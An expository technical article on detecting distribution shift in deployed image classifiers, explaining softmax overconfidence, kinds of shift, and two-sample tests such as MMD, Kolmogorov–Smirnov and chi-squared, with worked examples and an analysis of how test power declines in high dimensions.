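# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed image classifiers: why statistical tests struggle with images and small batches

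## What a monitor for a deployed classifier has to decide

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means noticing when a machine-learning model receives inputs from a different distribution than its training data. It matters for an image classifier, a program that assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, because the accuracy its developers measured before release holds only while incoming pictures resemble the ones they tested it on. Sun and Lampert, who propose an OOD detector in *KS(conf)*, point out that a system with perfect accuracy under the expected conditions may do no better than chance outside them.

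Measuring accuracy again would show whether the classifier still works, but that takes correct labels, which often come late or cost too much. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that in a hospital the diagnosis may follow the X-ray by weeks or months. A monitor therefore has to work without labels. It compares incoming images with a stored collection of normal images, the reference set, and alerts a person when the two no longer match.

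For example, a supermarket checkout might use a camera above the scale to photograph loose fruit and a classifier trained on twenty kinds of fruit to name it. One day the shop starts selling quinces, which are not among the twenty. Months later, a technician replaces the camera. Then a promotion begins, and for a week nearly all the fruit customers weigh is bananas.

### Why the classifier itself gives no warning

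The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax outputs add up to one whatever is on the scale, and they depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a quince, which is yellow and roundish, gets a logit of 5 for lemon, 1 for apple and 0 for banana, and the other seventeen logits are so low that they add almost nothing to the total. Softmax then gives lemon 98%. This figure compares lemon only with the other known fruits, and no step of the calculation checks whether the picture shows a known fruit.

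Training teaches a network features that separate its classes but doesn't push it to learn others, so the network may not be able to tell when an image belongs to none of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can confidently label it as one or the other. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. In the network's embedding (the internal features it computes before assigning a class), the dogs overlapped heavily with the cats, and a detector that measured distances in that space did barely better than chance.

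In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) took a classifier trained only on melanomas and ordinary moles and tested it on two other skin conditions, actinic and seborrheic keratosis. Its confidence on these was lower than on moles but about the same as on melanomas. A confidence threshold strict enough to reject images of the new conditions would therefore have rejected many of the melanomas too.

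Networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero) can be proved to make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. These networks divide the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. An input moved far enough in almost any direction eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows with distance and the top probability approaches one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) concludes that no method working on the classifier's output alone can recognise such inputs. But pixel values are bounded, so a photograph can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem is better read as a warning about the architecture than as a prediction about photographs.

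A classifier's confidence often does fall on unfamiliar photographs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across eight datasets, predictions tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best guess possible without looking at the input, which for the fruit classifier would be roughly the share of each fruit in the training data. Such a prediction has low confidence, which is a usable signal but not a dependable one. When Sun and Lampert showed five standard networks animals missing from their training data, confidence fell on average, but on bobcats it was higher than on the classes the networks had learned.

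### One image or a whole batch

A monitor has to decide whether the object now on the scale is an unknown fruit and, separately, whether the checkout's input has changed since last month. These decisions need different methods. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) calls the two tasks sample-level and window-level detection. Sample-level detection gives each image its own score and decision. Window-level detection uses a statistical test to compare a group of incoming images, the batch, with the reference set and gives one decision for the whole group.

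A batch can be abnormal even when every image in it is normal. If a shop sells twenty fruits in equal amounts, the chance that fifty independent pictures in a row all show bananas is (1/20)⁵⁰, effectively zero. A detector that looks at one picture at a time would miss this, because each picture shows an ordinary banana. Sun and Lampert give the example of a supermarket where customers suddenly buy only cheap products. Their extreme case is a transmission fault that freezes the feed on one ordinary image. A single-image test cannot detect this fault because it flags the frozen frames exactly as often as normal traffic, whereas their batch test detected it reliably from about thirty images.

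An image can also look suspicious on its own but go unnoticed in a batch. Suppose the classifier's confidence on ordinary fruit averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a child puts a toy car on the scale, for which the confidence is 0.25. That is suspiciously low for a single image, but in a batch of 100 it lowers the average confidence by only 0.006, while the average of a normal batch varies by about 0.02 from chance alone.

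Batches are good for detecting small changes that affect every image. If the new camera lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.05 on each picture, nobody could tell from one picture, because the drop is only a quarter of the normal spread. Averaged over 100 pictures, the same drop is two and a half times the chance variation. But the monitor can't give a result until the hundredth picture, by which time the checkout has already charged customers for whatever the classifier named, and the result does not identify the pictures responsible.

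### Three kinds of shift

The new camera is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the images change in appearance while the classes stay the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes this as a change in the distribution of images, P(x), but not in the relation between image and label, P(y|x), so a banana under a bluish lamp is still labelled a banana. Such a shift can still greatly reduce accuracy. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of wildlife cameras, cites a comparison of six models that lost about a quarter of their accuracy on cameras absent from their training data. Because a wildlife camera never moves, a model can learn to rely on the scenery behind the animal, which fails in a new forest.

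The quinces are a *semantic shift*, the arrival of classes absent from the training data. The classifier cannot label them correctly because it has no class for quinces. Kore and colleagues describe a clinical example, in which a chest X-ray classifier with only two classes may label a new disease "normal".

The banana week is a *label shift*. The known classes appear in different proportions, but pictures of each class look the same as before. Doctors call this a change in prevalence. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, stress that the right correction depends on the kind of shift. Adjusting the output probabilities to the new class frequencies can correct for a label shift, but it may make predictions much worse when the real cause is a new scanner.

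All three change the overall distribution of images and occur together in practice, so an alarm alone is not enough to tell which one occurred. The boundary between them can also be a matter of judgment. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates dogs from vehicles and is then given an image of a cat. The cat could count as a new class or as an unusual example of what is in effect an "animal" class.

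Some researchers avoid the difficulty by counting an image as OOD when the classifier gets it wrong, an approach known as failure detection. A correctly classified banana from the new camera is then in-distribution, although it is OOD under the statistical definition, which depends only on the distribution the image came from. A two-sample test uses the statistical definition and cannot detect whether the classifier was right.

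### The test and its two errors

Let P be the distribution behind the reference set and Q the distribution behind the batch. A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that P = Q and reduces the two sets to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger the more the sets differ. The *p-value* is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The operator chooses a *significance level* in advance, often 5%, and the monitor raises the alarm when the p-value is at or below it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) formulates single-image detection as the same kind of test with a sample of one.

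A test can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm (type I error) means rejecting the null hypothesis when P = Q, and its probability does not exceed the significance level if the test works as intended. A miss (type II error) means failing to reject the null hypothesis when P and Q differ. The probability of avoiding a miss is the test's *power*. The operator can choose the significance level but cannot simply choose the power, which depends on the kind and size of the shift, the number of images and the test.

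The probability that something has changed depends partly on how common changes are, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that this probability is 97%. Suppose one batch in a thousand comes from a changed distribution, and the test has a 5% significance level and 90% power. A thousand batches then produce, on average, about fifty false alarms and 0.9 genuine ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. For this reason, Sun and Lampert treat a low and adjustable false-alarm rate as a basic requirement. They expect real changes to be rare, and they cite studies in which operators faced with frequent false alarms ignored the system or switched it off.

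The guarantee on false alarms also assumes that the images are independent draws. A checkout camera that takes four pictures of every banana breaks this assumption. A batch of 100 pictures covers only 25 bananas, so batches vary more than the test allows for. Roschewitz and colleagues had the same problem with mammograms, which come four to an examination, so they kept the images from each examination together throughout the test.

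The lack of an alarm is weaker evidence of unchanged data than it seems. Kore and colleagues deliberately created a shift in their chest X-rays by raising the share of male patients. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, however strong the shift. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. The shift was just as real in the smaller samples, so reading "not significant" as "unchanged" would have been wrong every time. The lack of an alarm is informative only if the operator knows how large a shift the monitor would probably have caught at that batch size.

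An alarm also needs careful interpretation, because it shows that something has changed without showing whether the classifier performs worse. When COVID-19 reached the hospitals that Kore and colleagues studied, their test detected the change, with some delay, while the classifier's measured performance stayed about level. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that have no effect on the final layer's output. Every output stayed the same up to rounding error, but a test on the features raised the alarm all six times.

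### Measures of a detector and what they leave out

Most papers on OOD detection report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen in-distribution case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. When Sun and Lampert used confidence to detect the unfamiliar animals one image at a time, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.64, depending on the network.

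The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is usually reported alongside AUROC. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images pass, then report the share of OOD images that also pass. For scores based on logits, that share averaged over 60% across 14 models. Other authors call the OOD images "positive", so their FPR95 is the share of normal images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD ones. The definition is worth checking, although a high value is bad under either one. On aerial photographs, for example, Almansour and Tonguz got an AUROC of 0.72 and an FPR95 of 0.83 using the highest softmax probability as the score.

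Neither AUROC nor FPR95 shows whether a monitor keeps its stated false-alarm rate. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged but can make a previously fixed threshold flag everything or nothing. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with a breast-cancer classifier. Its AUROC for detecting cancer carried over to new scanners, but at the old threshold the balance between missed cancers and false positives shifted substantially. FPR95 does involve a threshold, but the evaluator chooses it from the evaluation data to give a true-positive rate of exactly 95%, whereas a deployed monitor's threshold has to be set beforehand.

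The direct way to check a monitor's false-alarm rate is to run the whole procedure on batches known to be unchanged and count the alarms. Sun and Lampert did this with 10,000 batches per setting. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distribution of confidence values, kept false alarms to the target rate. A z-test on the average confidence raised too many, especially with small batches, because it assumes a normal distribution that small batches do not follow. A chi-squared test on the predicted labels did far worse, probably because the batches often held fewer images than there were classes.

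Many evaluations don't test the detector on unchanged batches, or test it on only a few. The detection rate that Almansour and Tonguz report for their batch tests covers only shifted batches, so a detector that always raised the alarm would score 100%. Badea and colleagues did test unchanged batches and counted one or two alarms in thirty, about what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. But two in thirty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 22%. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent unchanged batches.

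## Running a two-sample test on images

A two-sample test needs a statistic and a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. According to *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025), kernel tests, including the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test explained below, differ mainly in how they choose the statistic and the threshold.

### Collecting the two sets

The operator collects the reference images before release, under the conditions in which the classifier is supposed to work. These images should not come from the classifier's training data. A network is usually more confident on images it has trained on than on new ones of the same kind, so a test on its outputs could detect a shift even when the new images are ordinary. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared shift detectors on image datasets in *Failing Loudly*. They trained their networks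 on one part of each dataset and took the reference images from another.

The test takes each image as a list of numbers. The list can be the raw pixel values (3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image) or something shorter, such as the fruit classifier's twenty softmax outputs. The procedure is the same either way, but the choice greatly affects what the test can detect.

Ready-made software runs the remaining steps. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, a manual page from the software company Seldon, describes a detector that takes a reference set and a significance level (5% in the examples). For each batch, it returns a yes-or-no decision, the p-value and the measured distance. The detector can also replace old reference images with recent ones. This helps when the fruit changes with the seasons, but if the lens slowly gets dirty, the detector can miss the change because the reference set will include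 images taken through the dirty lens.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD starts from a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two images. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and γ, the *bandwidth*, sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Two identical images have similarity 1. At a distance of γ the similarity is 0.37, and at 3γ it is practically zero.

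Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, express the squared MMD as a combination of three average similarities:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

In this formula, x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution P, and y and y′ are independent draws from the batch distribution Q. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the kernel is *characteristic*, as the Gaussian kernel is, the result is positive whenever P and Q differ, because images from the same distribution are on average more alike than images from different ones. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic, and it gives zero for any two distributions with the same means and variances, even if their shapes differ.

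With m reference images and n batch images, sample averages replace the expectations:

MMD²ᵤ = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums don't compare any image with itself. An image's similarity to itself is always 1, so including these pairs would make each set look more tightly grouped than it is. Leaving them out makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. The estimate can therefore be negative, even though a squared distance cannot, and it often is when nothing has changed.

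The name comes from an equivalent definition. A function that assigns a number to each image has a mean over P and a mean over Q, and MMD is the largest difference between these means that any function from a certain class of smooth functions can produce. Gretton and colleagues call the function that achieves it the *witness function*. Up to scaling, its estimated value for an image is the image's average similarity to the reference set minus its average similarity to the batch. After an alarm, an operator could look at the batch images with the lowest values for clues to what changed.

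### Choosing the bandwidth

The result depends heavily on the bandwidth, γ. If γ is close to zero, every image is similar only to itself, and the formula gives 0 + 0 − 0. If γ is very large, all images are equally similar, and it gives 1 + 1 − 2. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) explain in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* that both extremes lose all information about the data. The common compromise is the *median rule*, which sets γ to the median distance between all pairs of images in the pooled sets.

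Papers use the median to scale the kernel in different ways. Garreau and colleagues divide the median by √2, while Rabanser and colleagues divide the squared distance in the kernel by the median rather than by its square. MMD values from two programs are therefore comparable only if the kernels match.

Little theory supports the median rule. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions*, tried a range of bandwidths on simulated data. The median gave the highest power when two normal distributions differed in their means. But much larger bandwidths worked better with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, and a matching Laplace kernel. Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021) avoid relying on one bandwidth by combining tests that use many.

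### An example by hand

Suppose we keep only the average brightness of each photograph, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three reference photographs have brightness 1, 2 and 3. After the technician replaces the camera, three new photographs have brightness 5, 6 and 7.

The six photographs form fifteen pairs, with distances 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The median is 3, so γ = 3 and the similarity at distance d is exp(−d²/9):

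| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.895 | 0.641 | 0.368 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.018 |

Within the reference set, two pairs are at distance 1 and one is at distance 2, so the average similarity is (0.895 + 0.895 + 0.641)/3 = 0.810. The batch has the same spacing and the same average. Of the nine pairs that join a reference photograph to a new one, one is at distance 2, two are at 3, three at 4, two at 5 and one at 6. Their average similarity is 0.225. The estimate is then

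MMD²ᵤ = 0.810 + 0.810 − 2 × 0.225 = 1.17

Whether 1.17 is a lot depends on what the formula would give for two sets of three photographs from the same camera.

### Setting the threshold by reshuffling

One rejection threshold is valid for every distribution, but it is too strict for small batches. For two sets of m images each and a kernel that never exceeds 1, Gretton and colleagues prove that a test has a false-alarm rate of at most α if it rejects only when the MMD (not squared, and with the self-pairs included) reaches √(2/m) · (1 + √(2·ln(1/α))). With ten images per set and α = 5%, this threshold is 1.54. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41, so the test could never reject. The threshold falls below √2 only when each set has at least twelve images.

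Most monitors use a permutation test instead, which derives the threshold from the images themselves:

1. Compute the statistic for the real reference set and batch.
2. Pool all m + n images and shuffle them.
3. Call the first m images "reference" and the other n "batch", and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times, with a fresh shuffle each time.
5. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, and compute p = (1 + count)/(1 + M).
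6. Raise the alarm if p is at or below the significance level.

If 20 of 999 shuffles produce a statistic at least as large as the real one, p is 21/1,000, or 0.021. The extra 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the shuffles. Without it, p could be zero even when nothing has changed, and the false-alarm guarantee would fail. More shuffles make the p-value more precise but take longer. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a variant that avoids shuffling but loses some power.

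The six photographs can be split into a reference group of three and a test group of three in only twenty ways, so we can try them all. The real split gives 1.17, and so does swapping the two groups, which makes 5, 6 and 7 the reference. The other eighteen splits give values between −0.34 and 0.07. Two of the twenty reach the real value, so p = 2/20 = 0.10 and the test doesn't raise the alarm at the 5% level.

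With three reference photographs and three new ones, p cannot fall below 0.10, however bright the new pictures are, because swapping the two groups always gives a result that ties with the real arrangement. A larger reference set lowers this minimum. With twenty reference photographs and three new ones, there are 1,771 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0006.

### Why the images must be exchangeable

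The permutation test assumes that the images are *exchangeable* when nothing has changed, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent data, as *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) points out. For example, each card dealt from a shuffled pack affects which cards can follow, but every order is equally likely.

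Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability is enough to make a permutation test valid. If the images are exchangeable, and we know which ones are in the pool but not which came from the batch, every arrangement is equally likely to be the real one. The real statistic is then a random draw from the list of all shuffled statistics, so the probability that it lies in the top 5% is at most 5%. This holds for any statistic and any number of images, without a normal approximation.

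The permutation test fails for a checkout camera that takes four pictures of every banana, because shuffling spreads near-identical pictures across both sets. The shuffled sets then resemble each other more than two separately collected sets would, so the test's threshold is too low. The operator can fix this by keeping each banana's four pictures together when shuffling.

Some restrictions on the shuffles can push the false alarm rate above the test's significance level. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four independent numbers from the same distribution. The statistic is the sum of the first two, and the test uses only three arrangements: the real one and two that swap the first pair with the second. Half the time the first pair has the larger sum, and p is 1/3, so a test at a significance level of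 one third raises a false alarm half the time. The standard formula keeps the false alarm rate at or below the significance level if the permitted shuffles form a group, which means that carrying out one after another, or undoing one, always gives another permitted shuffle. Shuffling whole bananas meets this condition. For other restrictions, the paper provides a corrected formula that starts from a randomly chosen shuffle.

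The guarantee is exact if the bandwidth comes from the pooled images, because shuffling leaves the bandwidth unchanged. Seldon's detector can also save time by computing the bandwidth once from the reference set. To keep the guarantee exact, it would then have to recompute the bandwidth after each shuffle from the images assigned to the reference group. Skipping this step probably makes little difference with a large reference set, and it makes none if the operator computes the bandwidth from images not used in the test.

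The test checks whether the reference and batch images are exchangeable, so it can raise an alarm even without a new camera or a new fruit. Suppose the reference photographs cover a whole year and the batch comes from one sunny morning. The batch images all share the same light, so the test may reject even though such mornings are a normal part of the year. Rabanser and colleagues list correlation between successive images as an open problem for monitors that run continuously.

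### Testing one coordinate at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of single numbers. For each value v, it takes the fraction of reference images at or below v and the fraction of batch images at or below v. The statistic D is the largest gap between these fractions:

D = maxᵥ |F_ref(v) − F_batch(v)|

In the brightness example, all the reference photographs have a brightness of 3 or less and none of the new ones do, so D = 1, the largest possible value.

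The KS test needs no shuffling, because the distribution of D when nothing has changed is the same for all continuous data. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, study the following bound:

Pr(D ≥ d) ≤ 2·exp(−2 · mn/(m+n) · d²)

For large samples, the bound is almost exact at the 5% level. For two sets of equal size, it always holds with at least 458 images per set, but with fewer it can be slightly too low. For example, with three photographs in each set and d = 1, the bound is 0.0996, while the true probability is 0.10.

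An image has many coordinates, and each needs its own KS test. A thousand independent tests at 5% would produce about fifty false alarms per batch. The Bonferroni correction raises the alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the significance level and K is the number of tests. The probability of at least one false alarm is then at most K × α/K = α, even if the coordinates depend on one another. Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because they could not make strong assumptions about that dependence.

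They applied it to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each picture has 784 pixels, so the corrected threshold is 0.05/784, or about 0.00006. Comparing the sixes in the official training and test sets gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. Researchers generally treat the two sets as random draws from the same source, and the difference did not harm the classifier.

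### The gap that ten images must show

When the reference set is very large, mn/(m+n) is practically n, the size of the batch. The smallest gap that is sure to trigger the alarm then follows from setting the bound equal to the corrected threshold:

2·exp(−2nD²) = α/K, so D = √( ln(2K/α) / (2n) )

For ten images, one coordinate and α = 5%, ln(40) = 3.69, so D = √(3.69/20) = 0.43. For 1,000 coordinates, ln(40,000) = 10.6, so D = 0.73. The bound gives somewhat high values for such a small batch, and an exact calculation gives about 0.41 and 0.68.

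| Coordinates tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 20 (softmax outputs for twenty fruits) | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 150,528 (colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels) | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The required gap grows slowly with the number of coordinates, because K is inside a logarithm. But a gap of 0.73 is already very large. It occurs, for example, if all ten batch values lie above a level that 73% of the reference values stay below. If a coordinate follows a bell curve and the new camera shifts it by one standard deviation, the true gap is only 0.38. With ten images, the test would detect this shift only if the measured gap happened to be nearly twice the true one, whereas a hundred images would normally be enough.

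Rabanser and colleagues simulated many kinds of shift on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and tested the raw pixels. With ten images, KS tests with the Bonferroni correction detected 3% of the shifts, fewer than an alarm that went off at random on 5% of batches would have detected. The rate can be this low because neighbouring pixels are closely related and many pixels share exactly the same value, both of which push the true false-alarm rate below 5%. MMD detected 14% with ten images. With 1,000 images the two methods were about equal, at 54% and 55%.

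Separate KS tests on each pixel also miss changes in how pixels vary together. Suppose two pixels in the reference set are either both bright or both dark, with equal frequency, while in the batch exactly one of them is bright, each half the time. Each pixel is still bright half the time, so no KS test on a single pixel can detect the change, however many images the batch contains. MMD can detect it because it compares whole images.

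### Counting the predicted classes

A simpler test uses only the class that the classifier assigns to each image. Suppose a shop sells three fruits. The classifier labelled 300 reference pictures as 100 bananas, 100 apples and 100 lemons, and it labels a batch of 30 as 20 bananas, 5 apples and 5 lemons. If the proportions had not changed, bananas would make up the same share of both sets. There are 120 bananas among all 330 pictures, so the expected number in the batch is 30 × 120/330 = 10.9. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts O and the expected counts E over every class in both sets:

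X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here X² is 13.1. The test compares this value to a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of classes. With three classes, the p-value is 0.0014, so the monitor raises the alarm.

The chi-squared distribution approximates the distribution of X² poorly when the expected counts are small, as they were in Sun and Lampert's small batches. An operator can avoid the approximation by computing the p-value of X² with a permutation test. The test is still limited because a class label carries little information. For example, X² does not change when a new camera lowers the classifier's confidence without changing any label. Rabanser and colleagues found that the chi-squared test detected only 3% of shifts with ten images, and 57% with 10,000.

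### What consistency promises

A test is *consistent* if, at a fixed significance level, its power approaches 1 as both samples grow, for any fixed pair of different distributions. The MMD test with a Gaussian kernel and a fixed bandwidth is consistent, and so is the KS test on one-dimensional data. Separate KS tests on many coordinates are not, because they cannot detect changes like the one in the two pixels.

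Consistency is useful because a consistent test can detect any difference between the distributions, given enough images. But it only describes what happens as the sample size grows without limit, not how many images are needed for acceptable power. Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ.

A faulty checkout camera can illustrate their argument. Suppose the camera breaks and the software substitutes random pictures from a folder of 100 old photographs, all of them normal. The distribution now differs from the live feed because it contains only those 100 pictures, and a long enough run would reveal this through repeats. But ten random picks from the folder have about a 63% chance of all being different, in which case they are indistinguishable from ten live pictures. Averaged over all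 such folders, the power of any test at the 5% level is therefore at most about 40%. With 10,000 photographs in the folder, it is at most 5.5%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

Real shifts vary just as widely in how hard they are to detect. Rabanser and colleagues ran KS tests on softmax outputs. With ten images, the tests detected 67% of cases in which all the images came from a single class and some had also been rotated, moved and enlarged. When the shift was weak random noise, the same tests detected no cases with ten images and only 10% with 10,000.

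To estimate how often a test on ten images would detect a change, an operator has to choose a specific change and simulate it. Reddi and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to draw samples from two known distributions, run the test, repeat this many times, and take the share of runs that end in an alarm as the power. For the checkout, the operator could tint stored photographs blue and test ten at a time against untinted ones, repeating this a thousand times. If the test raises an alarm in 140 of those runs, its power is about 14% for that tint and batch size. A fainter tint would need its own simulation.

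## Why power falls as the number of dimensions grows

The result of such a simulation also depends on how many numbers describe each image. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, kernel tests lose power as dimensions are added, even when the change is inherently no harder to detect. Many users of MMD had believed that the number of dimensions mattered little, partly because Gretton and colleagues had proved that the error in estimating MMD does not grow with it. Reddi and colleagues argue that this belief confuses estimation with testing.

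### A small error is not enough

For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the estimate of MMD² has an error of order 1/√n at most, however many pixels the images have. But the test has to distinguish the true value from zero, which it can't do reliably if that value is much smaller than the error.

MMD is easy to estimate but hard to distinguish from zero, because the true MMD can shrink towards zero as dimensions are added. People usually expect testing to be easier than estimation, because it is easier to decide whether the mean of a normal distribution is zero than to estimate that mean.

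### Fair alternatives

Whether power falls as the number of dimensions grows depends on the change the researcher simulates. Suppose P is a normal distribution centred on zero, with independent coordinates of variance 1, and Q is the same distribution with a different mean. If the mean of Q is 1 in one dimension, then in d dimensions it could be (1, 0, …, 0), which shifts one coordinate, or (1, 1, …, 1), which shifts them all. Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate in one paper and found that power hardly depended on dimension. In another paper, Gretton and other co-authors shifted a single coordinate, and power fell quickly as dimension grew. Neither paper gives a reason for its choice.

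Reddi and colleagues propose a rule for choosing. They call a series of simulated changes *fair* if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q stays constant as dimensions are added. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability under one distribution and its probability under the other. It measures how much evidence each image gives to an observer who knows both distributions exactly. For two normal distributions with variance σ² in every coordinate and means that differ by Δ, it is

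KL = ‖Δ‖² / (2σ²)

Suppose a test must distinguish a standard Gaussian from one with the same covariance but a shifted mean. If the shifted mean is (1, 0, …, 0), the KL divergence between the two is 0.5 in any dimension, so the test's power can be compared fairly across dimensions. If the shifted mean is (1, 1, …, 1), the divergence is d/2, or 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Each added coordinate then provides new evidence, which can hide the test's loss of power.

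An observer who knew both distributions could detect the fair change from ten images with 94% power at the 5% level, regardless of the number of dimensions. A two-sample test has to rely on samples from the two distributions instead.

### The Gaussian case step by step

The decay of MMD follows from a short calculation. Take the two normal distributions above and the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²). In each coordinate, the difference between two independent images has variance 2σ². If the means differ by δ in that coordinate, its average contribution to the similarity is

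(1 + 4σ²/γ²)^(−1/2) · exp(−δ²/(γ² + 4σ²))

The kernel is a product over coordinates, and the coordinates are independent, so these averages multiply. Two images from the same distribution have an average similarity of S = (1 + 4σ²/γ²)^(−d/2). For two images from different distributions, it is S · exp(−‖Δ‖²/(γ² + 4σ²)). Therefore

MMD² = 2S · (1 − exp(−‖Δ‖²/(γ² + 4σ²))) ≈ 2S‖Δ‖² / (γ² + 4σ²)

where the approximation holds for small shifts. The squared distance between two images averages about 2σ²d, so the median rule gives γ² ≈ 2σ²d. Then S is (1 + 2/d)^(−d/2), which is close to 1/e, and

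MMD² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (σ²(d + 2)e)

Reddi and colleagues reach the same result with γ² = σ²d, because their derivation in effect uses a kernel with 2γ² in the denominator.

With ‖Δ‖ = σ = 1, MMD² falls from about 0.011 in 32 dimensions to about 0.00012 in 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) and about 0.0000024 in 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image). The KL divergence is 0.5 in all three cases.

The distances between images explain why power falls. At CIFAR-10 size, the squared distance between two images from the same distribution averages 6,144, with a standard deviation of 157. If the images come from different distributions, the average rises by only 1. The test therefore has to detect a drop in average similarity from 0.36800 to 0.36794.

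### How much power is lost

General theory guarantees that a kernel test has good power once MMD exceeds some multiple of 1/√n, and *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) notes that no MMD test can improve on this rate. The rate doesn't depend on dimension, but the MMD produced by a given shift does. Under the fair change, MMD² falls like 1/d, so the number of images would have to grow in proportion to d for the guarantee to keep applying.

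The actual loss is smaller, because the random variation of the estimate also shrinks as dimensions are added, only more slowly. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derive the power for a shift in the mean. With n images in each set, independent coordinates of equal variance and a weak shift, it is approximately

power ≈ Φ( n‖Δ‖² / (σ²√(8d)) − z )

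Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. MMD² shrinks like 1/d and its random variation like 1/√d, so the number of images needed grows like √d. The complete formula, which also allows for the variation that the shift itself adds, gives these values for ‖Δ‖ = σ = 1:

| Numbers per image | MMD² | Power with 10 images per set | Images per set for 80% power |
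|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.011 | 19% | about 50 |
| 3,072 | 0.00012 | 5.7% | about 400 |
| 150,528 | 0.0000024 | 5.1% | about 2,700 |

The formula is a large-sample approximation, so its values for ten images are rough. A very large reference set would halve the batch sizes in the last column. But with ten images and thousands of dimensions, the test raises an alarm barely more often than it would if nothing had changed.

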